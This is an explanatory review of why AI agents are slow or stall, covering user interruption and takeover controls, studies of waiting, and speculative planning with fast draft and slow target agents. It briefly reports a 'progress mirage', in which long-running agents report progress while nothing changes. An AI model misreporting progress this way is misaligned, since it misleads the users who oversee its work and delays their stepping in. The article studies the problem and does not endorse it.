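# Interrupting slow or stalled AI agents

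## Why agents keep people waiting, and what a user can do about it

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over several steps and can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses the steps, and ordinary software carries them out. People use agents to write programs, compare products, fill in forms and book travel. These tasks can take from seconds to several hours, and the user has to wait or do something else in the meantime. Interrupting an agent means stopping it or changing what it does next while it is working.

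In *Interactive Speculative Planning*, Hua, Wan and colleagues (2024) designed the first system around such interruptions, pairing a fast agent with a slow one. They expected users to interrupt when a step takes too long or when the agent's proposal for a step does not satisfy them. Many agent systems of the time accepted input only when the program prompted for it.

### The agent loop

Hua and colleagues tested their system on travel requests, including one from someone who wants to fly from Cincinnati to Norfolk for three days and has $1,400 to spend. An agent handles such a request in a loop, whereas a chatbot could answer with a single block of text. The program that runs the agent sends the model the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with an action, such as a search for outbound flights. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and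 sends everything back to the model. The model then chooses another action, such as searching for a return flight, finding a hotel near the centre or checking the running total, and the loop repeats.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, which may be the finished answer or a question. A step is one decision together with the action that follows from it. A turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's closing one, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. (The typical turn is much shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).)

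Because each decision depends on the last result, the delays add up. If step *i* takes *d*ᵢ seconds to decide and *a*ᵢ seconds to carry out, a turn of *n* steps takes (*d*₁ + *a*₁) + (*d*₂ + *a*₂) + … + (*d*ₙ + *a*ₙ) seconds. Some agents start several tool calls at once, which shortens the time spent carrying them out, but they still have to wait for the results before making the next decision.

### Where the time goes

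Hua and colleagues attributed agents' slowness to large models in heavy demand, the long reasoning the models write before each action, and the need to take actions one after another. Later measurements support all three causes and identify slow tools as a fourth.

A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so long reasoning means a long wait. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two freely downloadable models, Gemma and Qwen, on five sets of test tasks. Model calls took 71–98% of the running time, and over nine-tenths of that was spent writing output rather than reading input. With reasoning switched on, reasoning made up 46–68% of Gemma's output and 29–41% of Qwen's. Switching it off may not shorten the wait, because the agent may then need more steps. On data-analysis tasks, Gemma needed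 an average of 109 steps without reasoning and 18 with it.

Other studies put the model's share much lower. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed ten agent applications and found that in five of them the tools and their surroundings took at least as much time as the model. In an agent that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop alone accounted for over 70% of the time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that model reasoning took only 40–45% of the total time in coding tasks, while starting up the agent and its isolated environment took another 31–48%. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the same application can seem held up by its model on one set of machines and by its tools on another, as Chang and colleagues point out. A user therefore can't rely on a general figure to work out what a particular agent is waiting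 for.

Averages also don't show the long waits that people notice. On a web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), half of all tool calls returned within 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Chang and colleagues saw the same kind of model call take up to 30 times as long at one point in a run as at another. The wait can be even longer when an agent passes part of a job to a second agent and waits for its report, which the main agent treats as a single step. In one configuration, Yuan and colleagues recorded an average of 916 seconds, or about 15 minutes, for such a call on general-assistant questions.

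Some of the delay is unrelated to the task. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that when many requests reach a model at once, waiting in the queue replaces text generation as the longest part of a model call. The person planning the Norfolk trip may therefore find the hotel search slow simply because it runs at a busy hour.

Task length is another, less certain cause of delay. The program sends the model a record of the earlier steps each time, so later steps have more text to process. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two computer-use agents and found that late steps took up to three times as long as early ones. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimated would take a person under 30 seconds. Those agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, which are now old models, and the slowdown depends on whether the server can reuse its earlier processing of the text.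 In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the server could do this for 85–99% of the input, and reading took little time. But storing the processed text uses scarce memory. When they ran 25 agents on one server instead of 15, reuse fell from 99% to 19% and each agent's writing speed dropped by two-thirds.

### Slow, stalled or unwelcome

Suppose the screen has shown "searching for flights" for a minute. The airline's site may be slow, in which case the results will arrive. The agent may also have stalled, meaning it is still running but making no progress. Or it may be about to propose a flight the user will reject, such as one that fits the budget but leaves at 6 a.m. and has two changes.

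An agent can stall because a tool hangs or because the agent repeats itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result. In its tests with condensed histories, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not. This makes a loop a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that loops cause the failures, because hard tasks may produce both. Yuan and colleagues found a looser kind of repetition in Gemma with its reasoning off. Across one set of tasks, 95% of its 2,757 attempted file edits failed, and its longest run lasted 786 steps. Only an outside limit on steps, time, retries or spending is sure to end such a run, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how a loop that no such limit covers can continue indefinitely.

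A stalled agent can look busy because its trace, the running record of reasoning and actions that many interfaces display, keeps filling up whether or not the task advances. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) uses the term "progress mirage" for a long-running agent that reports progress while nothing outside it changes. An agent that looks stuck may be waiting for its user, or may only appear to be waiting. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists as a known fault that a task on an iPhone may appear paused after the user has already approved the action.

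The right response differs in each case. When a step is slow, it is usually best to wait, because a new search would have to start over. But a user who already knows the answer can skip the rest of the wait by supplying it, for example by typing in a flight number from an old email.

Waiting for a stalled agent gains nothing. Stopping it saves time and money, but may not fix the problem if the agent resumes with the same information. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71% of tasks, a small model, Qwen3-8B, still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the filter. Larger models may well do better, but the result suggests that a user who stops a stalled agent should also give it new information, such as a different booking site or a corrected date, or do the step by hand.

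When an agent proposes something the user doesn't want, the problem is a preference the user never stated, not the agent's speed. The step itself has worked. A correction is most useful before later steps build on the mistake. If the agent has already booked a hotel and a hire car around the wrong flight, the user has three bookings to undo.

### Ways of stepping in

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and described two controls: interruption, which lets the user pause or stop the agent at any point, and takeover, which lets the user assume control of the task environment or of particular steps. A wider definition of interruption suits current products better, since some of them let the user redirect the agent without stopping it. Under this definition, an interruption is any act by which a user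 stops a working agent or changes what it does next, which includes both takeover and redirection.

In a redirection, the user supplies new information or a changed goal, and the agent carries on without resetting or losing its progress. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides these messages into additions, revisions and retractions. For the Norfolk trip, the user might add that the hotel must take dogs, revise the return from Saturday to Sunday, or retract the requirement that the flight be direct.

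How quickly an agent responds to an interruption can depend on how the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, while a correction typed as the agent works waits until the running tool calls finish, and the model reads it before its next step. So if a user types "try another airline" during a 70-second page load, the model won't read the message until the page load finishes.

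Takeover means the user performs one or more steps by hand. The browsing agent in Google's Chrome has one button for taking over and another for returning the task, as Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains. A traveller might take over to choose a seat and then let the agent look for a hotel. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) identifies one group of users who step in rarely and late, and who often finish the task themselves instead of returning it to the agent.

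None of these acts reverses what the agent has already done. A traveller who presses stop a second after the airline has accepted payment still owns the ticket. Feng and colleagues note that a stop control also needs a rule for whether to abort the action in progress or let it finish, and a safe way to roll back recent actions.

With approval in advance, the agent may not act until the user agrees. The approval can cover a whole plan, as when Google's agent presents its plan and waits for the user to click "Start Task". It can also cover single actions, as in Claude Code's manual mode, which asks before every file edit and shell command. This lets the user catch a mistake before it happens, whereas an interruption may come too late. But each request adds a wait, and the agent sits idle whenever the user is away.

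In February 2026, Anthropic described approval of each action as Claude Code's default setting. According to its current documentation, interactive terminal sessions default to an automatic mode, in which a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Because this mode has fewer built-in pauses, users have to notice when the work is going in a direction they don't want and step in.

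Agents also stop on their own to ask the user for input. OpenAI's browsing agent pauses when it needs information or confirmation, and Google's asks the user to take over for steps such as a final payment. In a sample of half a million completed Claude Code turns, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When the agent asks, the user doesn't have to watch it, but this depends on the model recognising that it needs help. An agent that mistakes repetition for progress has no reason to ask.

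Interruption is therefore the remaining control when nobody foresaw the trouble and the model has not detected it. It is useful only if the user can interrupt in time and doing so improves the result. Timely interruption requires an interface that shows what the agent is waiting for and a program that can accept a change in the middle of a step without losing the rest of the work. Even then, interrupting may not improve the result, because a real user may be mistaken or may lose patience with a flight search that was two seconds from finishing. Hua and colleagues' system treats whatever the user types as the correct step, and under that assumption interrupting a slow step can only help.

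## How waiting affects people and their judgement of the agent

A user waiting for an agent has to decide whether to keep waiting, often knowing little except how long it has been. Research on computer delays began in the 1960s with the question of how long people can wait before they lose their train of thought. Recent experiments with chatbots and agents also examine what people conclude from a delay and what they pay attention to while they wait.

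### The classic limits

Software designers have long used three limits on response time: 0.1 second, 1 second and 10 seconds. They grew out of work by Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell discussed the subject in a 1983 textbook, and the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen gave the limits their familiar form in the 1990s.

Nielsen (2024), in *Time Scales of UX*, describes three limits on response time. If a letter appears within 0.1 second of a key press, users feel that they put it there themselves. If the delay is longer but no more than about 1 second, they notice it but keep their train of thought. They can hold their goal and next step in mind for about 10 seconds. After that, their attention drifts, and they have to find their place again when the computer responds.

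These are rough values. The Web Performance Calendar cites a 2017 study of mouse movements in which people began to notice delays at 34 to 137 milliseconds, with an average of 65. Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, called his numbers "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them on practised users doing real work.

Miller listed 17 kinds of request and gave most of them their own limit, such as one second for turning a page and two seconds for many exchanges in the middle of a task. He based the two-second limit largely on short-term memory. People halfway through a problem are holding several things in mind, and they forget more the longer they wait. They can tolerate a longer delay once they finish part of the task, which Miller called reaching "closure". He also thought that efficiency fell in sudden drops as delays grew, so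 for some tasks a ten-second delay might be as bad as a five-minute one. For delays longer than 15 seconds, he advised designers to let users do something else and collect the answer later.

Two of Miller's cases resemble work with agents. In one, an engineer runs a program they have just written. If the result takes longer than 15 seconds, the engineer turns to other things and may settle for an answer after fewer experiments. In the other, a manager overrides an automatic ordering system to choose a different supplier. Miller wanted the system to confirm within four seconds that it had understood, even if carrying out the change took minutes. The same rule makes sense for interruptions, because a user who types "try another airline" needs to know at once that the message has arrived, even if the agent can't act on it yet.

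The limits are mostly too short to apply to agents, though, because most agent turns last longer than ten seconds. A ten-second limit can't help a designer distinguish a one-minute wait from a forty-minute one. It is also unclear what counts as the response. An agent can display "searching for flights" in half a second, which meets the one-second limit, and then take ten minutes to find a flight.

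Nielsen originally advised showing users an estimate of when the computer will finish if a delay exceeds 10 seconds, as quoted in the University of Chicago's *Week 4* course notes. He thought feedback was especially important when delays vary a lot. Agents' delays vary this way, which also makes them hard to predict. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried using a language model to predict an agent's waits from the user's request and the early part of the run. They dropped the idea because the predictions were inaccurate and tended to overestimate the waits.

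Users also get less complete closure when they hand a task to an agent. The agent may come back with a question or go wrong, so they can't quite put the task out of mind. Miller noticed something similar in managers, who keep a command in mind to the extent that they expect to hear of a problem.

Nielsen's *The Need for Speed in AI* (2023) argued that the old response-time limits applied unchanged to AI tools because those limits come from the human brain. His emphasis had shifted by *Slow AI* (2025), which considers agents that run for hours or days. With these agents, user and computer no longer take turns, and users forget the context while they wait. The brain has not changed, but for waits this long Nielsen recommends helping users follow and resume the work, for example with partial results and notes on the agent's reasoning.

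### What people read into a delay

Delay is a drawback under the classic limits, but it can also affect how good people think an answer is. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with 240 adults in the United States who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three short tasks with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model. For 124 of them, the tasks involved creating new material, such as a slogan for a school collaboration tool. The other 116 asked the chatbot for advice, such as how to improve a reply to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become an artist.

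The chatbot began its answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay throughout. The program created the delay by requesting an answer straight away and holding it back until the time was up. It then displayed the answer at the same speed for everyone.

However long the delay, people sent similar numbers of prompts, copied and pasted about as often, and reported similar workloads. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice.

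Participants' opinions of the answers did differ with the delay. On a seven-point scale, average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. For usefulness, the 2-second group averaged 6.19 and the 9-second group 6.44, while the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. These effects are small. With other factors set aside, delay explained between 3% and 4% of the variation in each rating (partial eta squared was 0.037 for thoughtfulness and 0.032 for usefulness). Delay had no reliable effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. After a strict correction for testing seven ratings, the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would not remain significant, and the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) only just would. Tan and colleagues describe nine seconds as something of a sweet spot, but their ratings don't show that 20 seconds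 is worse.

When asked afterwards, about 27% of the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. The 140 people who had noticed one then described its effect on them, and some gave more than one answer:

- 63 said it made little or no difference.
- 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer as a result.
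- 20 suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. One wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off".
- 19 said the wait was acceptable if the answer was good.
- 12 changed how they worked, for instance by putting more into each prompt. Seven of them were in the 20-second group.
- 10 felt frustrated, anxious or distracted.
- 5, all in the 9-second group, used the time to plan or reread.

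A timer caused the pause, but some people took it as a sign of thought and others as a sign of a broken connection. Tan and colleagues suggest that some products might slow their answers on purpose, but warn that this could deceive users about how much reasoning the system has done.

The experiment can't show when people would interrupt, because the chatbot disabled its controls until the answer was complete. The waits were also short compared with those for agents. Tan and colleagues expect that when an agent takes minutes or hours, the length of a delay may matter less than how the product presents it and fits it into the user's other work.

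### The labour illusion

Tan's participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited, but many agents list their searches, files and commands as they go. Such a display may improve people's opinion of the work. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), a study of websites, found that people value a service more when they see signs of effort on their behalf, even if the result is the same.

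In one experiment, 266 people searched for flights on an imitation travel site. Some got the results instantly. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or a bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received the same flights. People who saw the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

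In the second experiment, 118 people each used an instant site and a slow one, then said which they would pick. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Buell and Norton argue that people credit the site with effort, feel grateful and so value the service more. Seeing the work seems to matter more than how much work is done. In a third experiment, some people read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait, and others watched a live display of the search. Those who had read the list thought the service had searched more sites (53 on average, against 28), but they valued it less (4.49 against 5.13). In a fourth, searching 36 sites instead of 3 did not reliably make people value the service more.

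When the result was poor, watching a service search lowered people's ratings of it instead of raising them. On an imitation dating site, people who received an unattractive match after watching 15 seconds of searching rated the service 2.47, while those who received one instantly rated it 3.24.

These findings don't fully agree with Tan's. A wait with no visible work put people off the travel site, but the chatbot's slower answers earned slightly higher ratings even though it also showed no work. People may expect a flight search to be quick and a chatbot to need time to think, but this is only a guess, because the studies also asked different questions.

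A user deciding whether to interrupt an agent usually doesn't know when it will finish and hasn't seen its result. Buell and Norton's participants were in an easier position, because a progress bar showed them when the wait would end and they judged the service after seeing what it had found.

### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Pu and colleagues call waits of up to a few minutes "micro-waits". They interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company, four each from software engineering, design and research, and asked each to describe their two or three most recent waits.

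The participants' main complaint was that they couldn't tell how long a wait would last. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching mostly felt like a waste of time, and many found the trace hard to follow. One participant regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

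Turning to something else during the wait was no better. Eleven people switched to other work and seven mentioned their phones or social media, which often distracted them for longer than they intended. Those who wanted to plan their next request had to open a new tab or chat, which had no information about the work in progress.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. It has access to the agent's conversation, trace and unfinished work, and it lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, along with ideas the user might explore. If the user asked for a web page to organise a shared meal, Sidecar might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes, or suggest tracking allergies. The user can ask questions and draft the next request there, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work or send the agent anything without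 the user.

Sixteen people from a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight made short videos and eight built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. People spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs when they had Sidecar and 35% when they didn't. They left the agent's tab during 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar and 26 of 56 without.

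The table gives the median answers to the main survey questions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first five differences remain statistically significant after a correction for the survey's 11 questions, and the last two are not significant.

| Survey question | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
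| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |

Mental demand doubled, plausibly because people had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to the agent's work, and new suggestions could arrive while they were still considering the last one. People welcomed suggestions about the current step, but suggestions about later steps felt like multitasking. A designer with no coding background wanted comments on fonts and spacing rather than on an algorithm.

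The two answers that barely changed matter most for interruption. Sidecar kept people near the agent without reliably improving their understanding of what it was doing. In interviews, six people said it had helped them discover unwanted decisions during a run, and one of them stopped the agent early because of such a warning. That is encouraging, but the study doesn't report how often people interrupted in each condition, and many participants said they had paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code.

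The time figures also need some care. The browser log could not detect phone use, and one participant stayed on the agent's page while looking at a phone. Sidecar was new to all participants, five of them mentioned its novelty, and they had no stake in the results. The study compared Sidecar with no support, so it can't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of having a chat box in the same tab.

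### How a stall can go unnoticed

Together, these studies suggest that a stalled agent could run on for some time before its user steps in. Users may mistake the delay for deliberation, especially if the agent's trace keeps filling up with searches that look like effort, or they may have switched to email and not see the stall. Pu and colleagues' participants still felt they had to keep watch after leaving the agent to work. One said "your vigilance is everywhere", because the agent might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment.

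This is an inference, since neither Tan nor Pu measured how people respond to a stall. A direct test would make an agent stall and time how long users take to stop it.

People might also make the opposite mistake and interrupt an agent whose work is going well. In Tan's experiment, the longest delays raised more suspicion of a technical fault, and a silent agent might do the same. Reading a delay as deliberation is sometimes right, since the model is writing out its reasoning during part of many waits. But people soon lost their good opinion of the dating site after a bad match, while a stalled agent may produce no result to disappoint them.

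The time lost to an unnoticed stall depends on how long the user expected to be away. Someone who expected a one-minute wait will probably check back soon, but someone who left an agent to work for an hour could lose most of that hour. They need software that detects the stall and alerts them, because a stalled agent won't trigger a message that it has finished.

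## Running a fast and a slow agent side by side

If agents finished sooner, users would have less time to lose track of what they were doing or overlook a stall. Hua and colleagues tried to speed agents up with speculative planning, in which a fast, less capable draft agent runs ahead of a slow, more capable target agent. The target agent also works out every step, and the system uses its answer when the two disagree.

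The idea comes from computer processors, which start on instructions they will probably need and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. Speculative decoding applies it to language models. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and a large model checks them all at once. Speculative planning predicts whole steps, such as a flight search, rather than tokens.

### How the two agents work together

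For the trip to Norfolk, the process would go like this:

1. Both agents start on the first step. The draft agent finishes first and proposes a search for outbound flights.
2. The program runs that search without waiting for the target agent, and both agents start on the second step using the results. The target agent now has two model calls running, one for each step.
3. The draft agent goes on to the third and fourth steps, and each time the program starts another call to the target agent.
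4. When the target agent finishes a step, the program compares it with the draft agent's version. If they match, the step is final and the work built on it can stand. If they differ, the program carries out the target agent's step instead, discards everything that followed the wrong one and restarts both agents from there.

The target agent chooses its own step from the same starting point as the draft agent, rather than grading the draft agent's proposal. The program then compares the two steps. They can arrive out of order, so the interface has to sort them before showing them to the user.

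A limit, *k*, controls how far ahead the draft agent can get. With *k* = 4, it proposes up to four steps and then waits until the target agent has finished all of them. Up to *k* + 1 model calls can run at once, *k* for the target agent and one for the draft agent. A higher limit lets the draft agent get further ahead, but it wastes more work when an early step is wrong.

### How much time this can save

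The total time for an ordinary run is the sum of the target agent's decision times, *d*ᵢ, and the times for carrying out the steps, *a*ᵢ. In a speculative run, the draft agent takes time *f*ᵢ to decide on step *i*. The run divides into stretches, each of which ends when a draft turns out to be wrong, the draft agent reaches the limit *k*, or the plan is complete.

If a stretch begins at step *s*, the target agent's answer for step *j* arrives after

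(*f*ₛ + *a*ₛ) + … + (*f*ⱼ₋₁ + *a*ⱼ₋₁) + *d*ⱼ seconds.

The draft agent must first get through the earlier steps of the stretch, and then the target agent needs its own time for step *j*. A stretch lasts until the latest of its answers arrives, so

total time = Σ (over all stretches) max (over steps *j* in the stretch) [(*f*ₛ + *a*ₛ) + … + (*f*ⱼ₋₁ + *a*ⱼ₋₁) + *d*ⱼ].

This formula leaves out the time it takes to carry out the last step of each stretch. The omission doesn't affect the following example, where steps take no time to carry out.

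For example, a plan might have four steps, with the draft agent taking 2 seconds per step, the target agent taking 8, and *k* = 4. The target agent alone would need 4 × 8 = 32 seconds. The table shows when the target agent would work on each step in a speculative run, leaving out the calls that the program discards.

| Step | Every draft right | Only the first draft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–8 s | 0–8 s |
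| 2 | 2–10 s | 8–16 s |
| 3 | 4–12 s | 10–18 s |
| 4 | 6–14 s | 12–20 s |

If every draft is right, the plan takes 14 seconds. If only the first is wrong, the program detects the error after 8 seconds, cancels the calls it has already started for steps 2 to 4, and restarts from step 2, so the plan takes 20 seconds. The total is the same if only the second or only the third draft is wrong, because each correct draft before the last step saves 6 seconds, the difference between the two agents' times per step. A wrong draft of the last step adds no time, since no later work depends on it.

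A low limit has the same effect as a mistake. With *k* = 2, the draft agent must wait after the second step, so the plan takes 20 seconds even if every draft is right.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the expected share of time saved when both agents work at constant speeds and there is no fixed limit: (*n* − 1)/*n* × *p* × (1 − *f*/*d*), where *n* is the number of steps and *p* is the chance that a draft is right. With four steps and perfect drafts, the saving is 56%, the same as the drop from 32 seconds to 14. At these speeds, the saving approaches 75% for very long plans, but only if every draft is right.

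### Time and cost in the original experiments

Hua and colleagues tested speculative planning with *k* = 4 on two sets of tasks. OpenAGI has 117 tasks that require a sequence of tools, such as restoring a blurry, noisy, black-and-white image. TravelPlanner consists of travel requests, including the one for Norfolk.

In three of the four pairings, both agents ran on GPT-4-turbo, and the target agent was slower only because it reasoned more. One target agent reasoned and chose an action in a single model call (chain of thought), and another used a separate call for each (ReAct). In the slowest, two copies of the model debated every step over two rounds. The fourth pairing used GPT-3.5-turbo to draft for GPT-4-turbo, without extra reasoning in either. This pairing has no TravelPlanner results because GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to produce a valid action there.

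The table gives averages per task, first for the target agent alone and then for the pair.

| Tasks | Draft agent | Target agent | Time (s) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | Direct answer | ReAct | 43.6 → 33.9 | 0.071 → 0.122 |
| OpenAGI | Direct answer | Chain of thought | 40.0 → 28.6 | 0.044 → 0.074 |
| OpenAGI | Chain of thought | Debate | 182.7 → 105.4 | 0.216 → 0.297 |
| OpenAGI | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | 5.8 → 4.6 | 0.0012 → 0.0012 |
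| TravelPlanner | Direct answer | ReAct | 176.3 → 137.3 | 0.104 → 0.158 |
| TravelPlanner | Direct answer | Chain of thought | 121.4 → 98.1 | 0.087 → 0.139 |
| TravelPlanner | Chain of thought | Debate | 733.1 → 568.1 | 0.399 → 0.594 |

Total time fell by 19% to 42%. The largest saving, with debate on OpenAGI, is the least certain. The target agent's times there averaged 183 seconds with a standard deviation of 421 seconds, so a few extremely slow runs may have inflated the average. The other savings ranged from 19% to 28%.

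Cost rose by between 38% and 71% in six of the seven comparisons and stayed level in the one with GPT-3.5-turbo. The agents wrote more tokens in all seven. But in the first row of the table they wrote only 6% more while the cost rose by 71%, so extra output can't explain most of the increase. A more likely explanation is the input, which the program has to resend with every extra call, even one it later cancels. *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that most of the draft agent's waste came from such input.

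### Whether the result stays the same

Hua and colleagues present the method as at least as good as the target agent alone. Whether that is true depends on how the program decides that two steps match. On OpenAGI, which has a small set of possible actions, they required an exact match, so the target agent also chose every step in the final plan.

The rule for TravelPlanner was looser because the agents fill in details such as cities and dates in free text. The action's name had to match exactly, but the details could differ by an edit distance of up to 0.3. Edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one text into another, and a threshold below 1 implies that this count was divided by the length of the text. Under such a rule, a search for flights from Cincinnati to Norfolk on 13 March would match one for 12 March, since only one character differs.

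Agents delivered a finished plan for 55.6% of requests with and without speculation, but speculation lowered the plans' scores on the benchmark's commonsense constraints in all three pairings. The score fell from 48.6% to 41.7% with ReAct, from 41.7% to 34.7% with chain of thought, and from 54.3% to 48.6% with debate. Hua and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, three drops of six or seven points contradict the claim that the method preserves quality under loose matching.

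Exact matching also has a weakness, because it guarantees individual steps but not the whole run. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEAP* that a model computing several answers at once can round numbers slightly differently than when it computes one. This tiny difference can change a word in a long piece of reasoning, then the decision, and then every step that follows. They checked for harm in 16 comparisons on tasks with tools. The number of successful tasks rose in eight comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in three. It never changed by more than three tasks, which suggests that the rounding differences are harmless on average.

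Exact matching can also reject good work. An agent planning a trip can look up hotels and flights in either order, but the program would count a difference in order as a mistake and throw away the steps that followed.

### Runs that became slower

According to the time formula, a speculative run can't take longer than an ordinary one, because even if every draft is wrong, the target agent works through the plan at its usual pace. In practice, almost every pairing had some tasks that took longer, mostly those with inaccurate drafts.

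Hua and colleagues give two reasons. The formula assumes that an agent takes the same time whenever it repeats a step, but a model may write a much longer answer on one run than on another. It also assumes that calls don't slow each other down, but the program sends several requests to the same service at once. The head start outweighs these delays when the drafts are good, but the extra requests only add load when the drafts are bad.

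In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later adapted the published code for Speculative Actions to τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. On airline tasks, the adapted system was slower and less accurate than the strong model alone, averaging 666 seconds instead of 305 and solving 72% of tasks instead of 86%. A method that keeps the strong model's decisions shouldn't lose that much accuracy, so the fault may lie in the code or its adaptation. The system also made more calls to the strong model than an ordinary run did, which would explain the extra time.

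### Acting before the check

In speculative planning, the program carries out the draft agent's step before the target agent has confirmed it. This hardly matters for a flight search, but if the target agent rejects a ticket purchase, removing that step from the plan doesn't cancel the ticket.

Hua and colleagues compare this risk to Spectre, a family of security flaws in processors that run instructions early. They advise against using their system for high-stakes tasks, and suggest having a person check the draft agent's actions or running them in an isolated environment.

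Later systems treat actions differently depending on whether the program can undo them. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets an action run early only if it is on a fixed list of read-only actions. *SPECMEM* (2026) labels each tool by whether it is safe to run before the check. The system can still draft a bank transfer, but it waits for confirmation before making it.

For programming tasks, *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted commands in private copies of the project's files. It keeps a result only if the main agent then asks for the same command and the files the command read have not changed. It never wrongly accepted a result in 4,010 audited cases. Discarding a private copy can't undo a message sent over the internet, so the system blocks such messages.

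Read-only actions also carry risk. A search reveals its contents to the website that receives it, even if the target agent would never have made that search. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) is about this privacy problem.

### Choosing how far to run ahead

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo are long out of date, and so are the original times and prices. Guan and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-4.1-mini, and varied the limit *k*. They also trained a small model to predict, during each task, how many steps the draft agent would get right before its next mistake. This number varies a lot within a task. On OpenAGI, the longest run of correct drafts in a task averaged 3.5 steps and the shortest 1.6, so any fixed limit will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

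The table gives their results for GPT-4.1-mini with a ReAct target agent. Extra cost is the amount above what the two agents would cost if each worked through the task once.

| Limit *k* | OpenAGI: time saved | OpenAGI: extra cost | TravelPlanner: time saved | TravelPlanner: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 34% | 15% | 62% |
| 4 | 25% | 95% | 23% | 206% |
| 6 | 26% | 176% | 24% | 347% |
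| Predicted, set to favour speed | 25% | 69% | 22% | 132% |

Raising the limit from 4 to 6 cost much more and saved almost no additional time. The predicted limit saved about as much time as a fixed limit of 4, at a smaller extra cost, and became useful after only three to ten practice tasks. Speculation was still expensive, so an operator has to decide whether cutting waiting time by a quarter justifies the added cost.

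### Faster and better drafts

A draft agent has to be accurate and quick, and these aims conflict. Xu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to imitate the choices of a target model about 50 times its size. Training raised how often it matched the target's next action from 2–25%, depending on the benchmark, to 64–75%. Across four benchmarks and two target models, tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast.

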